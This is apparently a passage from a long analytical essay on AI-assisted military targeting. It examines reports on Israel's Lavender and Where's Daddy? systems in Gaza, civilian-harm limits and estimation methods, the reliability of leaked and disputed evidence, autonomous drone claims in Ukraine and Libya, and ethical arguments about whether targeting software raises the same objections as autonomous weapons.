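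Someone then adds the shopkeeper to the Where's Daddy? software, which fairly junior officers could do. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. When the shopkeeper comes home, the software sends an alert and an officer marks the house for bombing. The sources said the army preferred to attack people at home, even when no military activity took place there, because they were easiest to find there through surveillance.

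Before the strike, software estimates how many civilians are in the house, and officers compare the estimate with the number the rules allow. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save its more expensive ones, and that this usually meant destroying the whole house. If the shopkeeper lived in a tower block, he might survive, because killing him there would take a more expensive bomb.

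Hours can pass between the alert that a target is home and the strike. In one case that a source described to +972 Magazine, officers understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family to another house, but two other families with children were still in the building. The sources also said that the army had dropped its usual check of who had died when the target was junior. Without that check, it would probably never learn that it had killed a civilian it had mistaken for a militant.

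According to this account, people chose the policy, the training data, the threshold, the names to track and the bomb, but none of them had to ask why the software had marked a particular man.

### Where the 37,000 and the 10 per cent come from

Four of +972's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The source called B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold for marking someone. The figure includes people the army never attacked. The military denied that any such kill list existed.

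According to the sources, the error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war. They manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A source said that "mistakes were treated statistically" from then on.

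A random sample of 300 would estimate the error rate to within about three or four percentage points, so sampling error matters less than what the staff counted as correct. If they used the word "operative" as loosely as the team that trained the software reportedly did, they might have counted a policeman as a correct identification. The rate also applies only to the threshold the army was using at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software rated as less likely to be operatives, and more of them are likely to be civilians. The real share of errors could therefore have been well above a tenth, particularly on days when officers were short of targets.

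Not all the sources regretted this. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is similar to Arkin's argument about fear and rage. Another source thought verifying the identity of a suspected junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time, and accepted that some strikes would kill the wrong person.

The sources disagreed about how long the army's mass bombing of junior militants in their homes lasted. E., an intelligence officer, said that the army did this only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. A. said that permission to kill up to 20 civilians with each junior target lasted for most of his service. A third source said that everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking systems, but not until some weeks into the war. If E. is right, the mass bombing was ending at about the time the army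 gave officers blanket permission to rely on Lavender. Lavender could then have caused far fewer deaths than +972's article suggests, unless officers were already relying on it heavily before they had permission. B.'s account of the first week implies that they were at least using it.

### How many civilians officers could put at risk

According to +972's sources, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians alongside each suspected junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. recalled a limit of 15 that fell to five after a week and then rose again. The sources said the army applied these limits to all junior targets, without weighing each one's importance against the expected harm.

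Kingsley and colleagues later found an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. This figure is the best supported because the reporters reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about them, and the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed.

| Period | Target | Civilians officers could put at risk | Source |
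|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Approved targets | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley and colleagues |
| From 7 October 2023 | Any militant, including the lowest-ranking | Up to 20 | Kingsley and colleagues |
| First weeks of the war | Junior militants marked by Lavender | 15 or 20, at one point 5 | +972 Magazine |
| From 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat | Up to 10, more with special permission | Kingsley and colleagues |
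| On several occasions | Senior commanders | More than 100 | +972 Magazine, Kingsley and colleagues |

On 8 October 2023 the high command capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. It removed the cap two days later. By late January 2024 officers needed special permission for nearly every strike that would endanger more than ten civilians, except strikes on the most senior commanders.

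For comparison, +972 cites General Peter Gersten, who was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the American-led campaign against Islamic State. Gersten said that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

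The highest reported civilian tolls that the army accepted in advance were in strikes on Hamas commanders. A source told +972 that the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in the strike on Ayman Nofal, who led a Hamas brigade, at Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. B. said officers knew that they would kill more than 100 civilians when they bombed a battalion commander in Shuja'iya, in Gaza City, that December. Software had little to do with either number, because intelligence officers still researched senior commanders individually. Kingsley and colleagues also report that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, had to approve strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians.

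All these limits applied to estimates, and the estimates were often poor. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. It then made roughly this calculation for each house:

*expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents who remained*

The formula assumes that every household in a sector emptied at the same rate, so a house with ten pre-war residents would count as holding five if half the sector's people had left. But people who stayed behind often gathered in one house, and power cuts could make an inhabited street look empty.

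On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was targeting a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers counted 52 inside that night and at least 42 dead. Because most of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of people in the house. An officer could therefore have estimated a toll well below the limit of 20 and approved a strike that killed more than twice that many.

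Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to hear who was nearby or tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time to do this for junior militants. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the formula, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal Israeli assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

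### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military says a person is in charge at every stage of targeting. In its account, which dates from June 2024 and was last revised in October 2026, the Gospel suggests physical objects that an analyst might look into, and Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military says an analyst must examine the sources independently before identifying anyone or anything as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says officers must weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm separately for each attack.

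The Israeli military described Lavender as "simply a database" in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024 as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with what a military officer had said a year earlier. +972 obtained footage of a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, in which "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The colonel said that the army ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) likewise concluded that both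 Lavender and the Gospel appeared to use machine learning, with criteria that an algorithm had developed.

The military has also changed how it describes the Gospel. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the following month that, by the military's own account, AI was selecting many targets in real time. Since 2024 the official position has been that the software cannot select or generate targets on its own. Both descriptions could refer to the same process if "produce" meant "suggest to an analyst". But the military emphasized speed in its earlier statement, and adopted the later wording after critics had objected to that speed.

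The disagreement over whether Lavender is a database is smaller than it looks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the accounts, suggesting that Lavender could be a layer of intelligence that a trained classifier fills in. It would then be a database, as the military says, and contain scores, as +972's sources say. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. That description is closer to the military's than to +972's. The military could also hold a list of suspects and still deny having a list of "confirmed" operatives, since the two are different.

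Whether analysts did the independent check matters more. The military mainly cites its directives, but an exhausted unit can ignore a clear directive. +972's sources could speak only for the units they knew. The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) quotes David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who warned in May against jumping to conclusions because Israel had given nobody independent access to the systems.

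### What later investigations added

The strongest later evidence on that check comes from Kingsley and colleagues, and it supports part of each account. At least eight officers told them that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, it was enough for his name to be in Lavender. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The check that +972 described therefore seems to have been the practice in some units, but probably not in all.

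Six officers also said that the databases sometimes held outdated information, which made it easier to mistake a civilian for a fighter. The air force had used up much of its pre-war target list within days, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of new targets each day. In a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024, the military responded that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the human-led process more accurate. It did not publish data that would let outsiders test this.

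Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including one that monitored evacuations from northern Gaza, and focused on the location data. Where's Daddy? and the evacuation tool apparently depend on mobile phones. The organisation concluded that phone location is too inaccurate to guide military decisions, especially after the war had wrecked much of Gaza's network. For the shopkeeper's family, this is a separate danger from Lavender's, because the location data could lead to the wrong house even if the name is correct.

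Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian deaths, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That was almost five times as many as the group had counted in any comparable period anywhere since its founding about a decade earlier. The count includes strikes regardless of how the army found the targets, so it is better evidence about the army's rules for strikes than about its targeting software.

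The same caution applies to a figure in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a late 2025 podcast interview with Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the Lavender report. The host, Ben Reiff, credited Abraham with revealing an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure cannot be read as Lavender's error rate, because it would include relatives killed alongside a correctly identified fighter and civilians shot by ground troops.

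Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion* summarises a recording that +972 and Local Call obtained of Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre. In July 2024 Dembinsky told about 100 people from the military and industry that the army was using Amazon's cloud storage and AI tools from Google and Microsoft.

In 2025 +972 and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that the army had used such material to plan air strikes. According to the podcast, Microsoft independently confirmed the reporting and cut off the unit's access to the technology involved. The podcast does not claim that Microsoft hosted Lavender. But systems that score and track people need enormous amounts of recorded communication, and a company that stores the recordings can withdraw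 its services.

The Israeli army has continued to expand its use of AI. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* describes a later campaign, with air strikes in Iran and Lebanon, in which headquarters, pilots and ground troops all used the same digital system and data.

Prosecutors have taken little action over the air campaign in Gaza. When Kingsley and colleagues published in December 2024, the army was known to have dismissed only two officers over it, for a drone strike on aid workers, and nobody faced charges. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reported in August 2026 that the military had reviewed 150 incidents of troop conduct in Gaza and opened criminal investigations into two: the killing of Rajab and her family, who were trapped in a vehicle and pleading for help by phone, and the killing of a group of Palestinian paramedics.

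## How far leaked and disputed evidence can support moral conclusions

Nobody outside the Israeli military has published an examination of Lavender, and the public account of Ukraine's 2024 test of autonomous drones comes from one drone maker. Philosophers and lawyers have had to judge both from what people with a stake in them chose to tell reporters. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the conclusion. Saying that an army should publish its error rates requires much less evidence than saying that a particular officer committed a crime.

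### What each kind of source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | Who gains | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six anonymous Israeli officers, on Lavender | What they did and saw in their own units | Critics of the war, and officers who would rather blame the software or their superiors | Approval logs, written orders, officers from other units |
| The Israeli military's denial | What its directives require, and any facts it admits | The military and its commanders | The directives themselves, and how often analysts rejected a suggestion |
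| A drone maker, on the 2024 test | What the drones were meant to do | The maker, who wants looser rules | Soldiers from the unit, video from another drone, Russian casualty records |
| Ukrainian investigators, on the wreckage of July 2026 | What hardware and code the drone carried | Ukraine, which wants support against Russia | Outside experts with access to the same memory |
| Sellers, on how well their drones work | That a function works in a demonstration | The seller | Trials by the buyer that also count the failures |

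Yuval Abraham, who reported on Lavender for +972 Magazine, says his sources range from people who feel guilty about what they saw to people who see nothing wrong with it and are happy to talk. An officer with no objection to the system is in one way the better witness to careless approvals, because he isn't trying to expose anyone. The officer called B. seems to have been partly like this. He trusted the statistics, but he also belittled his own part in the process. However, Abraham says the magazine's own investigations focus on exposing war crimes, and that most of what a source tells him over several hours is never published.

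Abraham wants at least three sources for a big claim that rests on testimony alone, and often finds four or five. Support for individual details about Lavender varies. All six officers said that it played a central role in the war, and four gave the figure of 37,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer describing his own routine, but commentators have quoted it as if it described the whole army. The Guardian's report on Lavender adds no independent confirmation because it drew on the same sources, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* points out. The New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues does add some, because it had its own interviews and military records.

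Some of the best evidence comes from people who were not taking part in the dispute. The Unit 8200 officer who lectured on finding "dangerous people" did so months before the war. He may have exaggerated what the system could do, but he had no reason to make it sound sinister. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that in May 2024 researchers found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data listed the population, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest families for each of 620 blocks of Gaza. It resembled press descriptions of the system that monitored evacuations, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm where it came from. The data is not evidence of how officers used Lavender, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of the tools.

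The admissions in a denial are its most useful part. In its reply to the Guardian, Israel's military, the IDF, acknowledged that it kept a database on members of armed groups, that analysts used information systems when identifying targets, and that it dropped some unguided bombs. It did not say how long an analyst's check took. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, noted in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that experts interpreted the process differently because the military had not disclosed this. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, treated the software as an early step before several approvals, while another commentator feared that people would become "cogs in a mechanized process".

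American officials who analysed Israel's approach told the journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of war but was "leaning in towards autonomous processes", according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026). These officials serve a government that arms Israel, so their criticism is stronger evidence than their finding that Israel acted lawfully.

Claims about drones more often come from people with a product or a cause to promote. Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the 2024 test to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he thinks Ukraine should relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting, and that he is building a 64-drone interceptor battery that needs a human only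 at the last step. His account therefore promotes his technology and supports the policy he wants.

Kokhanovskyy is a better source on how the drones were meant to work than on what they did, since by his own account in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, there was no video and no connection to the drones. Small Wars Journal reports that two Russian soldiers were killed. If that is right, someone must have learned of the deaths by other means, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone, and that evidence would be stronger than the maker's word.

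The Israeli officers were accusing their own side, while Kokhanovskyy was praising his own product, but both accounts warrant caution because both sources had a reason to exaggerate the machine's part. The officers would look less responsible if they had merely stamped a computer's list, and Kokhanovskyy's drones would look more capable if they needed no pilot.

Physical evidence is harder to distort. If the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, nobody could have been steering it by radio when it exploded, even if Ukraine had something to gain from saying so. Nvidia identified the computer module, which is a partial outside check on Ukraine's account. But Ukrainian officials chose what to show reporters, and outsiders rely on them to know what the drone's memory contained.

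Retelling has made this evidence look firmer than it is. Tu.no's Norwegian headline, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), attributes the finding to Ukraine. Katola's headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), omits this attribution. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, calls the strike one of the first "confirmed" cases and describes the drone as selecting and striking a gas station. According to the investigators, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall. None of the three sources presents a separate examination of the wreckage.

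### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier claim of a "first autonomous killing" shows how long such claims can stay unresolved. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes fighting in 2020 in which forces of the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon, and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

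The passage does not establish that any weapon attacked autonomously. The panel attributed the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so its sentence could be true even if remotely piloted aircraft carried out all of them. Programming a weapon to work without a link to its operator also doesn't show that anyone used it that way in a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone. Even so, The New York Times put the possibility in a headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021).

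STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But a news report in the AI Incident Database describes the drone as able to operate both autonomously and manually, and as purportedly using machine learning and real-time image processing. STM's denial could not settle the matter, because a company has reason to emphasise autonomy to buyers and human control to critics.

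Few of the people who could have established whether an operator chose the weapon's target had a reason to do so. The panel's job was to monitor UN sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo, so it mattered that the weapon was in the country, but hardly mattered how its target was chosen. To explain that, the operators and their Turkish backers would have had to discuss weapons that the embargo barred. And if a drone works without a link to its operator, there may be no recording of its final approach.

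The 2024 test has most of the same weaknesses, though its source makes a definite claim that soldiers died. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. The three victims are named, and the missing antennas show whether an operator might have been in control, which the Kargu-2's capabilities could not show.

### Four ways to argue from a disputed report

Writers on ethics and law have dealt with the uncertainty in four main ways, each with a different treatment of the report that some Israeli officers approved a junior target after checking only that he was a man.

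**Arguing conditionally.** If officers made only that check, their approval could not protect a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, and the army could not cite it as a safeguard. This reasoning holds whether or not the report is true. Kozlovski (2024) likewise begins *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* by arguing that +972's account reveals a destructive use of AI if it is correct, and is still a frightening illustration of what armies may soon do if it is inaccurate.

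The method shows what would be wrong with a practice, but a verdict on Israel also requires the "if" to be true. A conclusion that depends on several reported claims is riskier than one that depends on a single claim. Suppose it needs three, each 80 per cent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51*

or about one in two. Claims from the same six officers are not independent, so they may well all be true together, and the chance could be nearer 80 per cent. But one fault, such as the officers having come from unusually careless units, could undermine all of them at once.

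Kozlovski applies a sample's 10 per cent error rate to the 37,000 people marked and calculates that 3,700 were wrongly placed on a "kill list". That figure is right only if the error rate was the same for everyone marked. By the middle of the essay, Kozlovski has dropped the condition and writes of "the reckless reliance on Lavender" as a fact.

Some arguments rely on facts that both sides accept. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris, used the Israeli air force's announcements that it had attacked 800 targets after 20 hours and 3,600 after 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target, and thought diligent review implausible at that pace.

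Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied beneath the article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target. Cox also objected to the reliance on unnamed sources. Another problem is that during those days the air force was working through a list compiled before the war. The count is good evidence of haste, but it does not show how many targets came from Lavender or what anyone checked.

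*The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) draws a similar inference with more confidence. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot determine exactly how the systems work, yet calls it "clear" that Israel uses AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. It also cites the number of targets to support the view that humans lacked meaningful control. But a large staff checking files carefully could produce as many targets as a small staff approving a computer's list.

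*The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* treats the results of an attack as relevant but rarely conclusive evidence about its legality. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, gives patterns more weight in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (2023). He argues that an army might destroy one hospital by mistake or because fighters were using it, but is unlikely to destroy 50 for those reasons, though he says even this conclusion is tentative.

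Treated as an illustration, the male-only check shows how an approval step can exist on paper and protect nobody. Designers of such systems could respond by recording how long each approval takes and how often officers refuse. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use reported cases this way, as "indicative of trends" and not as a definitive description. An invented case, like the aircraft Sparrow imagined in 2007, would serve almost as well. But an illustration cannot show how common the practice was, and when it names a real army, readers will probably remember it as an accusation.

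Just Security's *Expert Guidance* sets out the law that applies to the Israel-Hamas war but expressly does not apply it to any alleged facts. Someone taking this approach to the male-only check would state the rule that attackers must take feasible steps to verify a target, but would not judge whether the officers broke it.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, goes a little further in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Schmitt has no first-hand knowledge of the systems, so judges them only "in the abstract" and finds nothing inherently unlawful about them. The 20-second check might be one step of many. But Schmitt has to rely largely on the military's own explanation to describe the systems, so this conclusion is also conditional. It amounts to saying that the systems are lawful if Israel uses them as it says it does.

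### What would survive if the Israeli account were right

The charges most specific to AI are that software picked out people to kill, that human approval was nominal, and that the army knowingly accepted one wrong name in every ten. These charges fail if Lavender only organises existing intelligence, analysts always check the sources independently, and a commander weighs each attack separately.

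Even if the military's account is true, a weaker worry about the data would remain. Schmitt grants that the benefit of these systems depends on the accuracy of the process that produces their output. If the records link a phone to the wrong brother, an analyst who consults the same records will repeat the mistake. The analyst's check is independent only if it uses evidence from outside the database. So the army would still have a duty to test and correct the database.

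Schmitt calls reports that analysts accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling", while noting that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine's. If the Israeli account is right, the army avoided this automation bias in Gaza, but it would still have to train people against it.

Objections to the rules for bombing would be almost as strong if Lavender had never existed. The evidence for the limit of 20 civilians per strike comes largely from military records, and someone can think 20 civilians too many for one junior fighter without relying on any claim about Lavender.

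The same is true of an argument about houses by Dannenbaum and Dill, in *International Law in Gaza*. They hold that a fighter's presence does not turn his family home into a military target, and that an army is attacking the house if it chooses a bomb that will flatten it when it could have killed him and left the house standing. Israel could answer that it aimed at the man and that the damage was incidental. The dispute would then be about proportionality and the choice of bomb, and how the man's name had reached the officer would not affect it.

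### Secrecy and the burden of proof

Suspending judgment until a court has ruled, as some defenders of Israel's conduct urge, would reward secrecy. The Israeli military holds the records that would show how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected. If critics must wait for official confirmation, an army can escape criticism by keeping quiet, and it has most to gain from doing so when its conduct was worst. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems. That is a reason for caution, but the military chose to keep those systems closed.

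Dannenbaum and Dill argue that the standard of proof should depend on what the judgment is for. The law of war has to guide soldiers before they attack, help other governments assess a war while it is going on, and hold people to account afterwards. A criminal court rightly demands strong proof before it punishes anyone, but a government deciding whether to keep sending weapons can't wait for such proof, because the people the law protects may be dead by the time it arrives. Microsoft likewise withdrew services from Unit 8200 without a court's verdict.

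Innocent armies keep secrets too, so silence is evidence against an army only to the extent that an innocent one would have spoken. Explaining how Lavender uses phone records might help Hamas avoid detection. Publishing the share of suggested targets that analysts rejected in October 2023 would help Hamas very little, so the Israeli military's silence on that is more suspicious. If silence were proof of guilt, anyone could prove an army guilty by inventing a charge that it could not answer without exposing its sources.

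Ukraine should face the same standard as Israel, even from those who sympathize with its cause. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the 2024 test, and its silence should not be read more generously than Israel's, because it holds much of the evidence that could settle whether the test happened.

Sassòli points out that the law of war does not oblige armies to reveal what they aimed at or what precautions they took, and calls this a serious shortcoming. He proposes that armies record the factual basis for their targeting decisions and publish the records after a time, without necessarily naming their sources. The records would also let an army answer false accusations. Keeping them would be fairly easy with software like Lavender, which could log every approval. A drone that flies without a link to its operator may leave only wreckage, often in enemy hands, but its army could still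 record the area and the kinds of object it chose before launch, and how the software had performed in tests.

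## The view that targeting software raises the same objections as autonomous weapons

The fullest version of this view began as an argument about autonomous weapons alone. Neil Renic, who studies armed conflict in Copenhagen, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, set it out in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), published on 1 December, within days of +972 Magazine's first report on the Gospel. Later that month, they applied the same argument to the Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023). They accepted that people still decided whether to strike, but called any comfort in this "misplaced". In their view, a human in the loop protects nobody unless that person still shows restraint and refuses to define the enemy too widely.

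### The argument of *Crimes of Dispassion*

Renic and Schwarz do not object to everything systematic in war. Armies have always organised themselves, and the laws of war are themselves standard rules. They object to killing in which classification and calculation crowd out judgment. Once they extend it to targeting software, their argument has five steps:

1. Killing of this kind sorts people into fixed categories, which leave out differences between individuals, including some that determine whether a person is liable to attack.
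2. An army that sees people only as members of a category comes to value them less.
3. The people who do the killing lose some of their capacity to judge and to hold back, because the system has settled most of what they would otherwise have to think about.
4. An autonomous weapon always kills in this way, since it can pick out a person only by matching data to a category.
5. Software that recommends targets sorts people in the same way and leaves its users little room to judge, even though one of them signs.

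Steps 1 and 4 depend on how recognition software works. It turns an image into an array of numbers, looks for features that were useful in its training examples, and gives a percentage for how well the image fits a label. Renic and Schwarz stress that the result is always an approximation and may have little to do with who someone is or what they intend. For example, the morally important fact about the shopkeeper who inherits his brother's phone is that he belongs to no armed group, and the call history doesn't show this.

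For step 3 they rely on Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who asked in 1973 what weakens people's ordinary inhibitions against violence. Kelman named three processes. In authorisation, someone with authority orders or tacitly approves the violence, and those who carry it out stop treating the decision as their own. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can acquire such authority without anyone giving an order, because it seems neutral and cleverer than its users. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so people concentrate on doing each task well and have fewer occasions to ask whether they should do it at all. An analyst who seldom investigates anyone from scratch may also forget how. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) discusses this danger as moral deskilling. The third process, dehumanisation, affects the killers as well as the victims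 in Kelman's account, because the killers no longer act on their own values.

B.'s account of approving Lavender's targets closely matches the processes Kelman describes. But The New York Times found that other Israeli units using a similar database checked much more carefully, so step 5 is true of some users in some conditions, not of the software in general.

Step 2 is less clear than it looks. Schwarz (2024) writes in *Devalued Humanity* that a person whom an AI system identifies as a target is "immediately objectified, and thus dehumanised". Yet the same essay adopts the philosopher David Livingstone Smith's definition of dehumanisation as a way of thinking about other people that precedes any violence. Software does not think about people in that sense, so on this definition it can dehumanise them only by changing how its users think. Whether it does so is a question for psychologists.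 If it does, the effect should be at least as strong with targeting software, which officers work with all day, as with a drone that has flown out of contact.

### Why Renic and Schwarz turn to history

To Arkin's point about fear and rage, Renic and Schwarz reply that people have also committed atrocities calmly and by procedure, and that taking emotion away does nothing to prevent those. (They have since argued with the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who answered in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), over whether such comparisons of soldiers and machines are useful at all.)

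Their examples run from the colonial wars to the recent past. In the Second Boer War, British troops swept the country in systematic drives, removed women and children because they could support the guerrillas, and counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Prisoners in Nazi camps wore coloured triangles that marked them as belonging to categories such as Jews, criminals or political prisoners. In Vietnam, the American military under Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to see anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. In the American drone campaign, officials first promised to kill only confirmed terrorists of the highest rank but ended up killing what one journalist called "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use. An intelligence source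 recalled that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector", the term for an identifier such as a phone number, before anyone had asked whether killing him was legitimate.

Renic and Schwarz deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They use the extreme cases because the features they worry about are easiest to see there.

The camps are still a poor comparison. Being Jewish made nobody liable to attack, so the category was an outrage however carefully the SS applied it. Membership of Hamas's military wing does bear on whether someone may lawfully be attacked, and the complaint about Lavender is that it identified the wrong people as members. In the Boer War and Vietnam, British and American commanders chose their aims and built systems to serve them, so the systems may have served a ruthless policy without making it ruthless. Deane Baker, a philosopher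 whom Renic and Schwarz criticise, similarly sees autonomous weapons as tools that reflect their users' intentions. The drone campaign is better evidence for Renic and Schwarz because, by their account, standards fell as the killing became routine.

In all these cases, people made the decisions to kill, so the history is more relevant to officers who approve a list of targets than to a drone that nobody is operating. The best evidence for this argument against autonomous weapons therefore comes from systems that kept a human in the loop.

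### Testing the older objections one by one

Kozlovski, a philosopher in Zurich, examined whether the standard objections to autonomous weapons also apply to Lavender. Kozlovski concluded that the reported practice defeats the obvious defence, that a recommendation leaves people in control because an analyst can reject it, must answer for approving it and can use moral judgment in deciding. In Kozlovski's view, this defence fails even against the objection about responsibility, which should have been the easiest to answer. The other objections apply to different degrees, and two of them contain separate claims that need separate answers.

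| Objection to autonomous weapons | Does it apply to software that recommends? |
|---|---|
| Distinction: a machine cannot tell combatants from civilians | Yes, whole |
| Moral judgment: nobody can reduce it to rules | Yes, whole, where the software scores people |
| Moral judgment: a machine cannot act for the right reasons | Only where the officer merely defers |
| Dignity: an attacker must treat the target as a person | In part, depending on what the officer considers |
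| Dignity: sending a robot to kill expresses disrespect | No, this needs a machine that strikes by itself |

The objection from distinction, that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians, may be even stronger for targeting software. A weapon that targets tanks has to recognise a large object of a known shape. Lavender, on +972's account, had to infer membership of an armed group from calls, contacts and habits, in a place where members share homes and phones with people who have never fought. In 2013 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that autonomous weapons could not comply with distinction or proportionality. Suchman has the same doubt about target generation in Gaza, and points out that outsiders don't know how the military validates its data or what assumptions lie behind labels such as "persons of interest". An analyst can catch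 some of the software's mistakes before an attack, which nobody can do for a drone that has lost its link. That is a reason to require the analyst's check, but the check doesn't make the software better at telling fighters from civilians.

**Moral judgment.** Even if a future version of Lavender agreed with its training labels every time, somebody would still have had to decide who counts as a Hamas operative. One of +972's sources wondered about a man who helps Hamas in various ways but draws no salary from it, and about a man who used to belong but has left. Whether either is liable to attack is a moral and legal question, but the software's output depends on whatever measurable signs stand in for membership. Kozlovski concludes that Lavender creates a truth rather than tracking one in the world. This goes too far, because a shopkeeper who is not a militant does not become one by getting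 a high score, and anyone who knew him could say so. But the labels do depend on a judgment about who counts as an operative, and a perfect accuracy rate would not show that judgment to be right.

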